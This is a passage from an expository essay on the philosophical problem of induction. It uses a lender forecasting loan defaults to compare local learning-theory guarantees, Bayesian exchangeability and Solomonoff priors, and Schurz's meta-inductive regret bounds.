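With 20 algorithms and 10,000 records, the second term is about 0.017. If the best of the twenty has an expected risk of 5% and the worst has one of 30%, cross-validation has an expected risk of at most 6.7% and anti-cross-validation has one of at least 28.3%. For any P, provided the records are i.i.d. draws from it, cross-validation has the lower expected risk whenever the expected risks of the best and worst algorithms differ by more than about 3.5 percentage points.

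Wolpert's tie between algorithms is compatible with this. His average describes a world where outcomes are coin tosses. All twenty algorithms are equally bad in that world, so it does not matter which one the lender keeps.

The guarantee is only relative to the twenty algorithms. If all of them are poor, cross-validation will return a poor one, and the lender's reason for expecting a good one among them must come from its knowledge of lending. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that for deep neural networks it is hard to separate the method from the class, so it is less clear what someone who uses one has assumed.

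### Guarantees as deductions

A guarantee like this is a deduction from stated premises, as are the results of the PAC theory that Aaronson recommends to philosophers. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, take a similar view of Bayesian statistics, which many people regard as the purest form of inductive reasoning. In their account, an analyst assumes a statistical model, deduces what it implies given the data, checks those implications, and changes the model if they are wrong.

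They illustrate this with their own work on income and voting in American states. Their first model assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. When they plotted the survey data against it, the fit was poor, so they let the effect vary by state. They found that the votes of rich and poor people differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to include ethnic groups, and the improved model failed too.

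This approach has the advantage of explicit premises, which people can test. The lender could check whether monthly default rates in its records vary more than they would if borrowers were i.i.d. draws, and drop the i.i.d. assumption if they do. Gelman and Shalizi would expect the assumption to fail eventually, since they think every model now used in the social sciences is false. But these checks, like a test set, are limited to past borrowers.

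### A regress instead of a circle

If each inference has its own assumption, the support for that assumption will usually come from another inference. That inference has its own assumption too, so Hume's circle becomes a regress.

Sober thought that the sceptical conclusion survived the move from one general principle to many specific assumptions. Norton (2013), *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction*, quotes him as saying that an observation supports a hypothesis only relative to a background theory, so present observations alone never justify a prediction. Okasha is more hopeful. He says that if all induction relied on a single principle, it would rest on "an enormous, untestable assumption about the way the world is", and that having to defend one specific assumption after another seems less bad.

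Norton argued in 2003 that the regress might end harmlessly, because tracing the reasons back leads through ordinary facts of science and perhaps to brute facts of experience that need no further support. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, replies that on Norton's theory induction could never have started, because a person must already know the fact that licenses an inference before learning anything from it. Just before gaining their first piece of inductive knowledge, a person knows only what they have observed, what follows from it by deduction, and perhaps some truths of reason. A licensing fact, such as the uniformity of elements, goes beyond all of these, so they could only have learned it by induction, which they have not yet done.

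Norton could avoid this by saying that the licensing fact has to be true but doesn't have to be known. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, finds versions with and without the knowledge requirement in the 2003 paper and argues that neither solves Hume's problem. Kelly objects to the version without it because defenders of universal rules could likewise say that their rule is justified as long as the world happens to suit it. The lender's trust in its model would then be justified simply because the loan market turned out to be stable.

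In 2013 Norton answered that the story of a first induction is a fable, since nobody knows how our distant ancestors thought. He also doubted that anyone could have observations without general knowledge, because even recognising a red ball requires knowing something about balls and red things. Kelly had considered this argument in 2010 and found it unclear which generalisation a person must know to see that a ball is red.

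Norton's main reply is that the parts of a mature science support each other like the stones of an arch, whereas Kelly pictures knowledge as a tower in which each stone rests only on those below it. Astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law of gravity implies that planets move in ellipses, and the planets' orbits are also evidence for Newton's law. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (Norton 2025) adds an example from archaeology, where radiocarbon dating and traditional historical dating support each other.

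Norton thinks that scientists rely on an unsupported hypothesis for a time, much as masons prop up the stones of an arch until the last one is in place, and that they must later find independent evidence for it. Ptolemaic astronomers calculated the distances of the planets by assuming that the planets' spheres were packed closely together, but they never found independent evidence for this assumption. Copernicus's hypothesis also gave distances, and Newton's mechanics later supported it.

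This is a good description of how scientists support their claims, but it does not answer Hume. Kelly notes that there are possible worlds with the same past as ours in which our methods will fail from now on. People in such a world would have built the same arch by today. Norton can say that the arch strongly supports the claim that bismuth will melt at 271°C tomorrow, but Hume asked why support of that kind should count for anything. Kelly likes the theory as an account of scientific practice and does not think it needs to answer Hume to be a good one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also conclude that the local view does not escape the sceptical argument, since tracing back the assumptions behind a learning algorithm soon leads out of machine learning and to the original problem of induction.

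The lender is still better off with the regress. It cannot investigate whether nature is uniform, but it can investigate whether job loss causes most defaults, and might find that this is false. How much this helps depends on how much is already known about lending. Marc Lange, in *Okasha on inductive scepticism*, disputes that we are entitled to the background beliefs Okasha relies on, and argues that scientists often have to generalise with very little theory. A lender offering a new kind of loan in a country where it has never worked is in the same situation. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, adds that good local inductions involve general principles, which also need support. Norton's fact about elements, for example, covers every sample of every element, including untested ones.

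### Drawing the sample at random

The guarantees for empirical risk minimisation and cross-validation also assume that the data are i.i.d. draws. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this and say that one can weaken the assumption to stationarity but not much further. The local view therefore needs a local fact to support it, and such a fact exists in one kind of case.

Suppose the lender has 100,000 closed loans in paper files, and nobody has counted how many ended in default. A clerk numbers the files, uses a random number generator to make 2,000 picks, each with an equal chance for every file, and reads the files that come up. The picks are i.i.d. because the clerk made them that way. It makes no difference whether the defaults come in clusters, or whether the economy changed over the years that the files cover. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the default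 rate among the picks is within about 0.030 of the rate in all 100,000 files. (If the clerk never picks the same file twice, the picks are no longer independent, but Hoeffding proved that the inequality still holds.)

This is an inference from observed to unobserved cases, since at least 98,000 files remain unread, but the clerk did not have to assume that the unread files resemble the ones the clerk read. Norton says that random sampling licenses the inference from a sample to a population. The clerk does have to assume that the generator gave every file an equal chance of selection. Tests of such generators and knowledge of how they work support this assumption, so the regress continues, but it no longer involves the behaviour of borrowers.

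Some philosophers think that even random selection is unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Donald Williams and David Stove argued that most large samples closely match the population they come from, so any particular sample probably does. Critics reply that this works only for random samples. Henderson sees a worse problem in the final step. Even if a procedure usually gives matching samples, it doesn't follow that this sample, with its particular default rate, is probably one of them. Defenders of the argument also accept that nobody should use it if they have reason to think the procedure favours some individuals over others.

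Next year's applicants fall under that exception. They are not in the files, so the clerk's procedure gave them no chance of selection. The lender cannot fix this with a better procedure, because nobody can draw at random from a group that includes people who have not applied yet. If it approved a random selection of this year's applicants, two years later it would know a good deal about how the rest would have done, but not about the people applying by then.

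### What the lender could cite

For next year's applicants, the lender has to rely on facts about lending. Some of these are rules that have not changed, such as its approval criteria, the loan terms and the law on recovering debts. The lender can check these rules directly and controls some of them. They exclude some differences between P and Q, but the applicants and the economy can still change.

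Knowing the causes of default would help more. If people default mainly when their income no longer covers their payments, the lender has some reason to expect this to remain true when incomes fall. The invariance view relies on relationships of this kind. But the lender's knowledge of the causes comes from past borrowers, and new causes can appear. For instance, a new form of credit might let people run up debts that the lender cannot see.

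The lender could also cite its record through past recessions, which at least shows how a model performed when conditions changed. But if the 10,000 borrowers lived through two recessions, the lender has seen only two cases of a recession, however many borrowers each one affected. Nobody drew those recessions at random, and even if they were i.i.d. draws from a fixed source, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that a model's average error rate over the two was within 0.96 of its expected value, at 95% confidence, which excludes almost nothing.

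In Kepplinger and Vidyashankar's toy model, the lender needed a limit, Δ, on the difference between the old and new default rates. Local facts can supply that limit, though the old records alone cannot. Suppose that 4% of borrowers who keep their jobs default, that 40% of those who lose them do, and that the lender has grounds to expect both rates to hold. If the share of borrowers who lose their jobs changes by at most three percentage points, the overall default rate will change by at most 0.03 × 0.36, or about 1.1 percentage points, which the lender can use as Δ. Anyone with relevant evidence can dispute each of these figures. The three-point limit is the hardest to defend because unemployment has sometimes risen by more than that, and the lender may only be able to give its own estimate of how likely a larger rise is.

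## The Bayesian view that stability is a prior belief

A lender that makes its own estimate of the probability of a large rise in unemployment has begun to reason as Bayesians do. Bayesians hold that a person should assign a probability to every possible set of data, including those in which next year's borrowers behave quite unlike last year's. These initial probabilities are the person's prior. When data arrive, the person conditionalises, replacing each probability with the probability given the data. On this view, an expectation that P and Q will be close is part of the prior.

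Most Bayesians think that a rational person's probabilities must be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, but that rationality does not dictate the prior. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls this the establishment view and traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Followers of the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff go further and recommend a particular kind of prior, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express.

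### Exchangeability as a judgement about one's own information

For de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief. Calling borrowers exchangeable therefore means that this person considers the order of the cases uninformative. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate this with an urn of white and black balls in unknown proportions, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. The proportions never change, and no draw affects another. But the person learns something about the contents from each draw, and so changes what they expect next. Fortini and Petrone add that a person who judged the draws independent would learn nothing from them.

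De Finetti's theorem describes what the judgement commits a person to. Suppose the lender regards an endless sequence of borrowers as exchangeable. Then there is exactly one distribution μ over repayment rates p such that its probability for any particular sequence of n borrowers, h of whom repay, is

∫₀¹ p^h (1 − p)^(n−h) dμ(p).

This is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. The lender's probabilities match those of someone who thinks borrowers repay independently at a fixed rate p but is unsure what p is. The lender must also assign probability 1 to the observed repayment rate converging to some limit, and μ is the lender's probability distribution over that limit.

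As an answer to Hume, de Finetti's theorem explains why it is coherent to learn from frequencies. The quantity p^h(1 − p)^(n−h) is largest when p equals the observed rate h/n, so conditionalising shifts weight towards rates near that value, and the forecast moves with it. A lender contradicts itself if it judges its borrowers exchangeable and has an open mind about the rate, but still ignores the record. De Finetti showed that anyone who judges an endless sequence exchangeable has already accepted a version of the uniformity principle, though he did not prove the principle itself.

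μ determines how far the forecast can move. Suppose the lender considers only the healthy economy, with a 2% default rate, and the sick one, with a 10% rate. If 20 of its first 100 borrowers default, the lender will become almost certain that the economy is sick and forecast 10%. It will keep forecasting 10% no matter how long the true rate stays at 20%.

The theorem fails for finite sequences. Suppose that exactly two of ten loan files record defaults, and a clerk opens the files in random order. The sequence is exchangeable, but after one default the chance that the next file records another falls from 2/10 to 1/9. In a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, a default can never make the next default less likely. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) gives the more extreme example of a random ordering of the numbers from 1 to N, which is exchangeable but never repeats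 a number. Ten i.i.d. draws from ten numbers would avoid a repeat only about once in 2,800 attempts.

The gap is smaller for yes-or-no outcomes. A shuffled record of 10,000 cases with exactly 5,000 repayments is exchangeable, and independent tosses of a fair coin would produce that exact count about 0.8% of the time. Vovk also notes that the equivalence nearly holds when a finite sequence is the start of a much longer exchangeable one. To use the theorem, the lender must therefore judge a long sequence of future borrowers exchangeable with those in its files, which is the step Hume questioned.

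### Eighty repayments, then twenty defaults

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the forecast for someone who starts by treating all repayment rates as equally likely. If 80 of 100 borrowers repaid, the probability that the next one will is

∫ p^81 (1 − p)^20 dp / ∫ p^80 (1 − p)^20 dp = (80 + 1)/(100 + 2),

or about 0.79. This is the rule of succession. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, gives a general form in which other numbers replace the 1 and the 2. These numbers act like imaginary past borrowers. A lender that begins with the equivalent of 19 repayments and one default would forecast (80 + 19)/(100 + 20), or about 0.83. After 10,000 borrowers with the same repayment rate, both lenders would forecast 0.80.

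Now suppose that the first 80 borrowers all repaid and the last 20 all defaulted. The forecast for the next borrower is still 0.79, because only the counts enter the formula. Most people would conclude from this record that something had changed at borrower 81. But a lender with an exchangeable prior considers all of the about 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible orderings of 80 repayments and 20 defaults equally likely. The lender could test for signs of change, but no result would affect its forecast.

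The lender could forecast 0.79 only because it was completely certain of exchangeability, meaning that order did not matter. Suppose it instead gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that everyone repays up to some point and everyone defaults after it, with all 101 possible switching points equally likely. Under this hypothesis, the record has probability 1/101. Under Laplace's prior, the probability of exactly 80 repayments is also 1/101, but divided equally among all the possible orders. The record therefore multiplies the odds of a switch by 5.4 × 10²⁰, and the forecast falls from 0.79 to almost zero.

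### Weaker judgements

De Finetti studied partial exchangeability for cases where order or type may matter. In Huttegger's example, a person tosses two similar but distinguishable coins and treats tosses of the same coin as exchangeable, but not tosses of different coins. Each coin then has its own unknown bias. If the prior links the biases, tosses of one coin affect forecasts for the other.

The lender could treat years as it would treat the coins. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that next year's repayment rate will equal the past one and a 10% chance that it will be a new rate, with all rates equally likely. After 80 repayments in 100 loans, it estimates the past rate at 0.794, so its forecast for next year is 0.9 × 0.794 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.76. After 8,000 repayments in 10,000 loans, the forecast is 0.77. More records from the same past year would make the estimate of the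 old rate more precise but would not change the 10% chance of a new one.

Another option is Markov exchangeability, under which the probability a person gives a sequence depends only on its first outcome and on how many times each outcome follows itself or another. If the sequence keeps returning to its starting outcome, the person's probabilities form a mixture of Markov chains, processes in which the probability of each outcome depends only on the one before. In the record of 80 repayments and then 20 defaults, a default followed a default 19 times, and a repayment never followed a default. With a uniform prior on the chance of repayment after a default, the probability that the next borrower repays is (0 + 1)/(19 + 2), or about 0.05, compared with the exchangeable lender's forecast of 0.79 from the same record.

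Stationarity is an even weaker assumption. *Bayesian Inference for Stationary Data on Finite State Spaces* (von Rohrscheidt, 2017) uses a theorem that every stationary sequence is a unique mixture of ergodic ones. Assuming only stationarity therefore requires a prior over all ergodic processes. Exchangeability narrows this to the i.i.d. processes. Von Rohrscheidt describes the full range as "overwhelmingly large", and a lender would have to learn from a single history which process it faces. A lender that expects its default rate to keep climbing cannot assume even stationarity. It has to put the form of the change into its prior, and often doesn't know enough to do so.

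### Coherent and wrong

The usual argument for coherence is that a person with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). Coherence protects the lender from losses that are certain in advance, but not from losing money because its applicants have changed. It also does not require learning, since weighting the eight oatmeal histories equally is coherent but rules out learning.

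As Huttegger presents him, de Finetti replies that no stronger justification is available, because there are no basic beliefs that reason requires of everyone. A person can still be rational in learning in a way that fits their own assumptions, and irrational in relying on a learning rule while denying the assumption behind it. Rudolf Carnap, in his early work, had wanted a stronger justification, and thought that a person with no evidence about order ought to assume exchangeability. De Finetti held that this judgement requires knowledge of the situation and can't be derived from ignorance. The lender's case supports de Finetti, since the lender may not know how interest rates affect repayment, but this ignorance is no reason to treat a borrower from a year of high rates like any other.

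De Finetti concedes Hume's point about the starting beliefs and defends only how people revise them afterwards. (Sterkenburg notes that de Canson, in a 2025 paper, questions both the history and the success of this conditional kind of justification.) The lender learns exactly what it has assumed, which is useful, but gets no reason to think the assumption is true. Like a follower of the local view, it can investigate the facts behind its assumption and conditionalise on what it finds, but its prior also determines how those findings bear on the assumption.

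### Rival hypotheses and the word "grue"

Karl Popper saw that if two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, conditionalising on that evidence does not change the ratio between their probabilities. This difficulty bears directly on distribution shift. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* illustrates it with the hypotheses that all swans are white and that all swans are black except those in Raleigh, which are white. No number of white swans in Raleigh can favour either hypothesis.

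In the lender's case, one hypothesis might be that 80% of borrowers repay, and another that 80% repay through December and 40% from January. Every record from before January has the same probability under both hypotheses. If the lender considers the first a thousand times more probable, that ratio comes from its prior, and a larger sample of past borrowers will not change it.

The future can resemble the past in incompatible ways, so assuming that it will resemble the past is not enough to give the first hypothesis more weight. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. Something is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. All the emeralds that people have observed are both green and grue. The next emerald will be green if it resembles past ones in being green, but blue if it resembles them in being grue.

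"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions observation, but whether a definition has to mention observation depends on which words we start with. Suppose a community grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to observed blue things and unobserved green ones. Its members would have to define "green" as "grue if observed and bleen if not", so "green" would seem artificial to them.

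The same trick works on exchangeability. Call a loan "timely" if it closes by December and the borrower repays, or if it closes later and the borrower defaults. In the lender's record, 80 of 100 loans were timely. A lender could coherently judge loans exchangeable with respect to timeliness, and the rule of succession would then give a probability of 0.79 that the next loan is timely. If that loan closes in January, it is timely only if the borrower defaults, so the lender would expect default with 79% probability. An ordinary lender that judges its borrowers exchangeable has already chosen repayment, rather than timeliness, as the way in which they will be alike.

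### A prior that favours short programs

Solomonoff's prior offers a reason for preferring the steady hypothesis, namely that a shorter program can express it. Imagine a universal computer, which can run any program, and feed it a program made by tossing a coin for each bit. Solomonoff's prior probability for a data sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x. In the notation of *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, this is

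M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum covers every program p, without surplus bits, whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To forecast the next outcome, one conditionalises as before.

Neth compares two toy programs in Python. A program that prints zeros forever needs only a loop and an instruction to print. One that prints ten zeros and then ones also needs a counter, a limit and a second instruction to print. If the switch comes at an arbitrary date, the limit can add many bits to the program. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a simple code that writes a number in binary, preceded by enough zeros to show where it ends. The number 10,000 then takes 27 bits, so the date alone divides the weight of "switch after borrower 10,000" by 2²⁷, or about 134 million. A switch at some unspecified later date is much more probable, because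 there are many such dates. Under this code, all the dates after borrower 10,000 have a combined weight of about one in 9,000, before counting the instruction to switch. Memorable dates can take fewer bits, since a short program can compute a number like one trillion.

This prior allows for change as well as stability. A default rate that climbs by a fixed amount each year, or follows a regular cycle of boom and slump, also has a short program. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture giving some weight to every computable probability distribution will almost certainly converge to the true probabilities if the data come from one of those distributions, even a non-stationary one. De Finetti's lender had to decide beforehand which kinds of change to allow for, whereas a lender using this mixture allows for every kind that a computer could generate. As Sterkenburg points out, though, the belief that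 nature is computable is itself an assumption.

The mixture also has a guarantee that holds for every sequence, however long. Its total log loss exceeds a rival's by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the rival's weight in the mixture. A forecaster's log loss on a case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of one half gives a loss of one bit. The bound holds because the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the rival gives it.

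Suppose a rival to the mixture knows that the repayment rate will fall from 80% to 40% after borrower 10,000. Specifying when the rate falls adds 27 bits to the rival's program, and so to the bound on how much more the mixture can lose than the rival. After the fall, a lender that kept forecasting 80% would lose about 0.55 bits more per borrower than the rival, so it would use up those 27 bits in about 49 borrowers. The rest of the rival's program loosens the bound further, but the mixture must still adapt quickly to stay within it. It can because it sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A lender that waits two years for outcomes may approve thousands of loans after the fall before it sees whether any were repaid.

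### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language, so a prior that favors short programs faces Goodman's problem again, with the choice of language in place of the choice of words. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the shortest program for zeros followed by ones is shorter than the one for zeros alone. A prior based on that machine assigns more probability to a switch, for the same reason that a prior based on an ordinary machine assigns more probability to continued zeros.

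Defenders answer that the choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so each of the two priors gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, and their forecasts almost certainly converge. But the translation program can be of any length, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any distribution over sequences of a given finite length can be produced by choosing a suitable universal machine. However many borrowers the lender has seen, there is a machine whose prior makes the next one likely to break the pattern.

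A prior that can learn every computable sequence cannot itself be computable. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that, for any computable forecaster, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing an outcome the forecaster did not predict. That sequence is computable, but the forecaster never learns it. The usual response is to use a computable approximation of the prior, for instance by limiting how long the search for programs may run. But *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that very powerful computable predictors must be complex.

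Neth's dilemma is that the two defences undermine each other. Solomonoff priors converge because each gives some weight to everything the others give weight to. But any computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Two approximations may therefore disagree forever, and more evidence can drive them towards complete disagreement. If the lender relies on an approximation, it still has to defend its choice of language, because convergence is guaranteed only for the exact priors, which it cannot use.

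Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the mixture's reliability, even in the ideal case. The mixture is reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, which many other weightings would also do. He also notes that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal for a suitably chosen machine, so the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. This is a strong objection to the claim that the theory justifies simplicity. It does not affect the 27-bit calculation, but that calculation assumed a language in which switches take many bits to describe.

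Sterkenburg takes the same view of neural networks. Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that a network with randomly set parameters was much more likely to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm could shorten. Some researchers see this as a sign that networks approximate Solomonoff's prior, which would partly explain why they generalise. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but thinks it reveals one particular inductive bias, which will suit some data and not others. One would still have to ask whether a bias towards compressible functions helps when, say, a change in the law breaks an old pattern.

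### Simplicity from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute simplicity, and their result about learning from past problems implies that past success cannot establish the right bias either. They propose measuring program length from an "information vantage point", which is all the information the forecaster already has. Formally, the computer can consult a store q, which might hold a copy of the World Wide Web. A program that prints *Hamlet* is long if it has to contain the text but short if it can point to a copy in q. The new prior, M^q, is the chance that a random program with access to q produces the data. The store also contains programming languages, so a short program can find and use a better one if the forecaster has it.

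Their Theorem 3 compares M^q with a rival forecaster that runs on code p. For any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant.

Here MI^q(p : x) is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of x rises when the computer has access to p as well as q. It measures how much information the rival's code adds about the data beyond what q provides. The constant depends only on the basic computer.

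The proof uses the fact that a prior with access to p gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives them. The difference in loss is therefore at most log(M^p(x)/M^q(x)) plus a constant. This log ratio equals the information about the data that p adds to q, minus the information that q adds to p. Extra information cannot reduce the probability of the data by more than a constant factor, so the second term is never far below zero. Dropping it gives the bound. A further theorem shows that a short program cannot be expected to create such information, even with random numbers.

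Suppose a rival's code contains the date on which repayment rates will fall. If a central bank has already announced an interest rate change for that date, the announcement is in q, and M^q can use it too. If q contains no hint of the date, the rival has up to 27 bits of information that the lender lacks, which it must have got from another source or by luck.

This answers the problem of language better than the appeal to convergence does, because it concerns the information a forecaster has now. But it does not settle Goodman's riddle. If all of a community's information were expressed using "grue" and "bleen", the hypothesis that emeralds are grue could be the accessible one, and Theorem 3 would hold for its forecasters too. M^q is also incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues present it as an ideal that generalist AI systems can aim for, and believe that current ones may roughly approximate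 it.

They also admit that nobody can be sure M^q will predict accurately, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. If next year's borrowers change in a way that could not be predicted from q, a lender using M^q will lose money, and so will its competitors.

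## The optimality view that good prediction needs no stable world

The optimality view holds that we can justify a forecasting method by comparing it with the alternatives, even if nobody can show that its forecasts will be accurate. For example, a lender that loses money only when all its competitors do has at least not chosen a worse method than theirs. Defenders of this view accept Hume's conclusion that no method is provably reliable, but they try to prove that one method will do nearly as well as the best available alternative, whatever happens.

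### If anything works, induction does

Hans Reichenbach defended induction in this way in the 1930s. He used the straight rule, which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. If 80 of 100 loans have been repaid, the estimate is 80%. If the repayment frequency settles towards a limit, the straight rule will eventually get as close to it as anyone likes, and no method can find a limit that doesn't exist. Reichenbach concluded that induction works if anything does. He compared the forecaster to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

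The argument fails because a forecaster can succeed without finding a limit. Suppose loan outcomes come in runs that double in length: one repayment, two defaults, four repayments, eight defaults and so on. The share of repayments swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every outcome. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, repeats a more extreme counterexample from Wesley Salmon, in which an oracle foresees events in a world with no pattern.

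Reichenbach replied that an inductive forecaster would notice the oracle's success and follow it. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, says that Reichenbach never made this idea precise, and doubts that the straight rule could work on events and on forecasters' records at once. Reichenbach's long-run argument also gives no reason to prefer any particular forecast today, because a rule that gives arbitrary estimates for the first million loans and then switches to the straight rule will converge to the limit too.

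### Ten methods and a weighted average

Gerhard Schurz turned Reichenbach's reply into a theorem by separating two levels of induction. Object-induction projects patterns in events, such as loans, while meta-induction weights the available prediction methods by their past success. Schurz took the mathematics from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning.

In each round of a prediction game, every method in a finite pool forecasts the next outcome. The meta-inductivist sees these forecasts before making its own, and then everyone learns the outcome. Forecasts, outcomes and losses all lie between 0 and 1, and a method's success in a round is one minus its loss. The loss must be convex, which means that the loss of an average of several forecasts is never larger than the average of their losses. The distance between forecast and outcome is a convex loss. With this loss, if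 repayment of a loan counts as 1, a forecast of 0.8 for a loan that is repaid has a loss of 0.2.

Copying whichever method has done best so far, the obvious strategy, can go very badly. Suppose one method always forecasts repayment, another always forecasts default, and each outcome is the opposite of what the method currently ahead forecasts. The copied forecasts are then wrong every time, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time.

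Averaging prevents this. After n rounds with m methods, Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, gives each method a weight proportional to

e^(η × past success), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)),

and forecasts the weighted average. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so a method whose total success is 50 points higher than another's has about 880 times its weight. On any sequence of outcomes whatever,

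best method's success rate − meta-inductivist's success rate ≤ 1.78 × √(ln m / n).

For m = 10 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 0.085. If the best of the ten methods has a success rate of 0.95, the weighted average of their predictions has a success rate of at least 0.865. The bound limits the meta-inductivist's regret, which is its accumulated loss minus that of the best method in the pool, measured on the outcomes that occurred. It holds whether the outcomes are i.i.d., drift, or are chosen by an adversary who knows the weights.

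But the guarantee is relative to the pool, so if all ten methods are poor, their average is too. If the best method has a success rate of 0.55, the bound guarantees only 0.465, which is less than the 0.5 that forecasting one half every time always scores on yes-or-no outcomes.

### Why the bound needs no assumption about borrowers

The proof is short if the forecaster knows the number of rounds in advance and keeps η fixed. Since success is the number of rounds minus the accumulated loss L, weights of e^(−ηL) give the same average. Let W be the sum of these weights, so W starts at m.

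1. In each round, every weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−η × loss). By convexity and the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality, ln W falls by at least η times the loss of the average, minus η²/8.
2. After n rounds, ln W is therefore at most ln m − ηL(average) + nη²/8.
3. W is at least as large as the best method's own weight, so ln W is at least −ηL(best).
4. Together, these give L(average) − L(best) ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8.

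Setting η to √(8 ln m / n) makes the right-hand side √(n ln m / 2), the form of the bound in *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction*. Per round, this is √(ln m / (2n)), or about 0.034 for the ten methods. The constant of 1.78 is larger because it applies when n is not known beforehand.

On the local view, the same expression, √(ln m / (2n)), limited how much worse the lender's chosen model could be than the best model, but only if the borrowers were i.i.d. draws. This proof applies Hoeffding's lemma to the weights, which behave like probabilities and which the forecaster sets, so the bound holds however borrowers behave.

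Some loss functions allow a much smaller regret. For log loss, Sterkenburg shows that exponential weights with η = 1 are the weights that Bayes' rule produces from equal priors. The total regret is then at most log₂ m bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten methods, however long the game lasts. Solomonoff's mixture has the same guarantee, with a weight of 1/m for each rival. But a forecaster who uses these weights because of the guarantee does not have to believe that any of the ten methods is true.

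### When the best method changes

Standard regret compares the forecaster with the best single method in hindsight. Suppose one of the lender's methods is right for the first 500 rounds and wrong for the next 500, a second does the reverse, and no other method is right more than half the time. The bound then guarantees a success rate of only about 0.415, although someone who switched from the first method to the second after round 500 would have been right every time. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* warns that standard regret can become practically vacuous in such cases.

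Tracking regret compares the forecaster with the best sequence of methods that switches at most S times. The forecaster can keep it low by treating every such sequence as a separate method. Ten methods, 1,000 rounds and at most one switch give 89,920 sequences. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, about 11.4, so the margin rises only from 0.085 to 0.19. In the example, the average must now have a success rate of at least 0.81.

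Allowing ten switches raises the margin to about 0.50, which makes the guarantee very weak. Schurz has shown that a forecaster can match the best switching sequence in the long run by keeping records only for the original methods, if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Meta-induction can therefore be optimal without stability, but it is accurate only if some method in the pool stays good long enough for the forecaster to weight it heavily.

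### From meta-induction back to induction

To justify ordinary induction, Schurz needs an empirical premise as well as the proof that meta-induction is optimal. The premise is that methods which project observed patterns into the future have so far done better than astrology, guesswork and other alternatives. Someone using meta-induction should therefore favour ordinary induction at present, and Schurz concludes that doing so is justified. Hume objected that it is circular to use past success as evidence of future success. Schurz avoids this circularity because he uses past success only as an input to a strategy that he has already proved optimal by mathematics alone.

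Sterkenburg thinks this argument largely succeeds, but that it requires induction to be far ahead of its rivals. Suppose induction has 10% of the weight and ninety rivals have 1% each. Induction has more weight than any single rival, but if the rivals all make the opposite forecast, the weighted average will be close to theirs. Sterkenburg adds that even if induction has an overwhelming lead, the argument justifies following it only for now, because the track records may change. Schurz accepts this but does not see it as a defect, since the support for a scientific theory also depends on the evidence to date.

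Leah Henderson doubts that the argument justifies even the next inductive forecast. A clerk who tosses a coin may reach the same decision as a careful model about today's applicant, but that does not justify tossing coins. She argues that agreement with the weighted average does not justify induction either. If induction succeeds, it does so because of how the world is structured, not because of what makes the average optimal. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agrees that the condition she criticises, on when two methods are close enough to share a justification, is too strong, but replies that his argument needs only a much weaker one. Either way, the lender can avoid the problem by using the weighted average itself.

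Wolpert objects that for every prior, or weighting of possible worlds, on which meta-induction beats a method that favours the worst performers, there is another on which it loses to that method. Schurz replies that the regret bound holds on each sequence separately, so it does not depend on the prior. If the lender can see the contrary method's forecasts, it can also add that method to the pool, and will then do nearly as well whenever that method does well. This answers Wolpert as far as regret is concerned, but it does not show that the average will beat a method outside the pool, or that the best method in the pool will predict well.

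### Which methods belong in the pool

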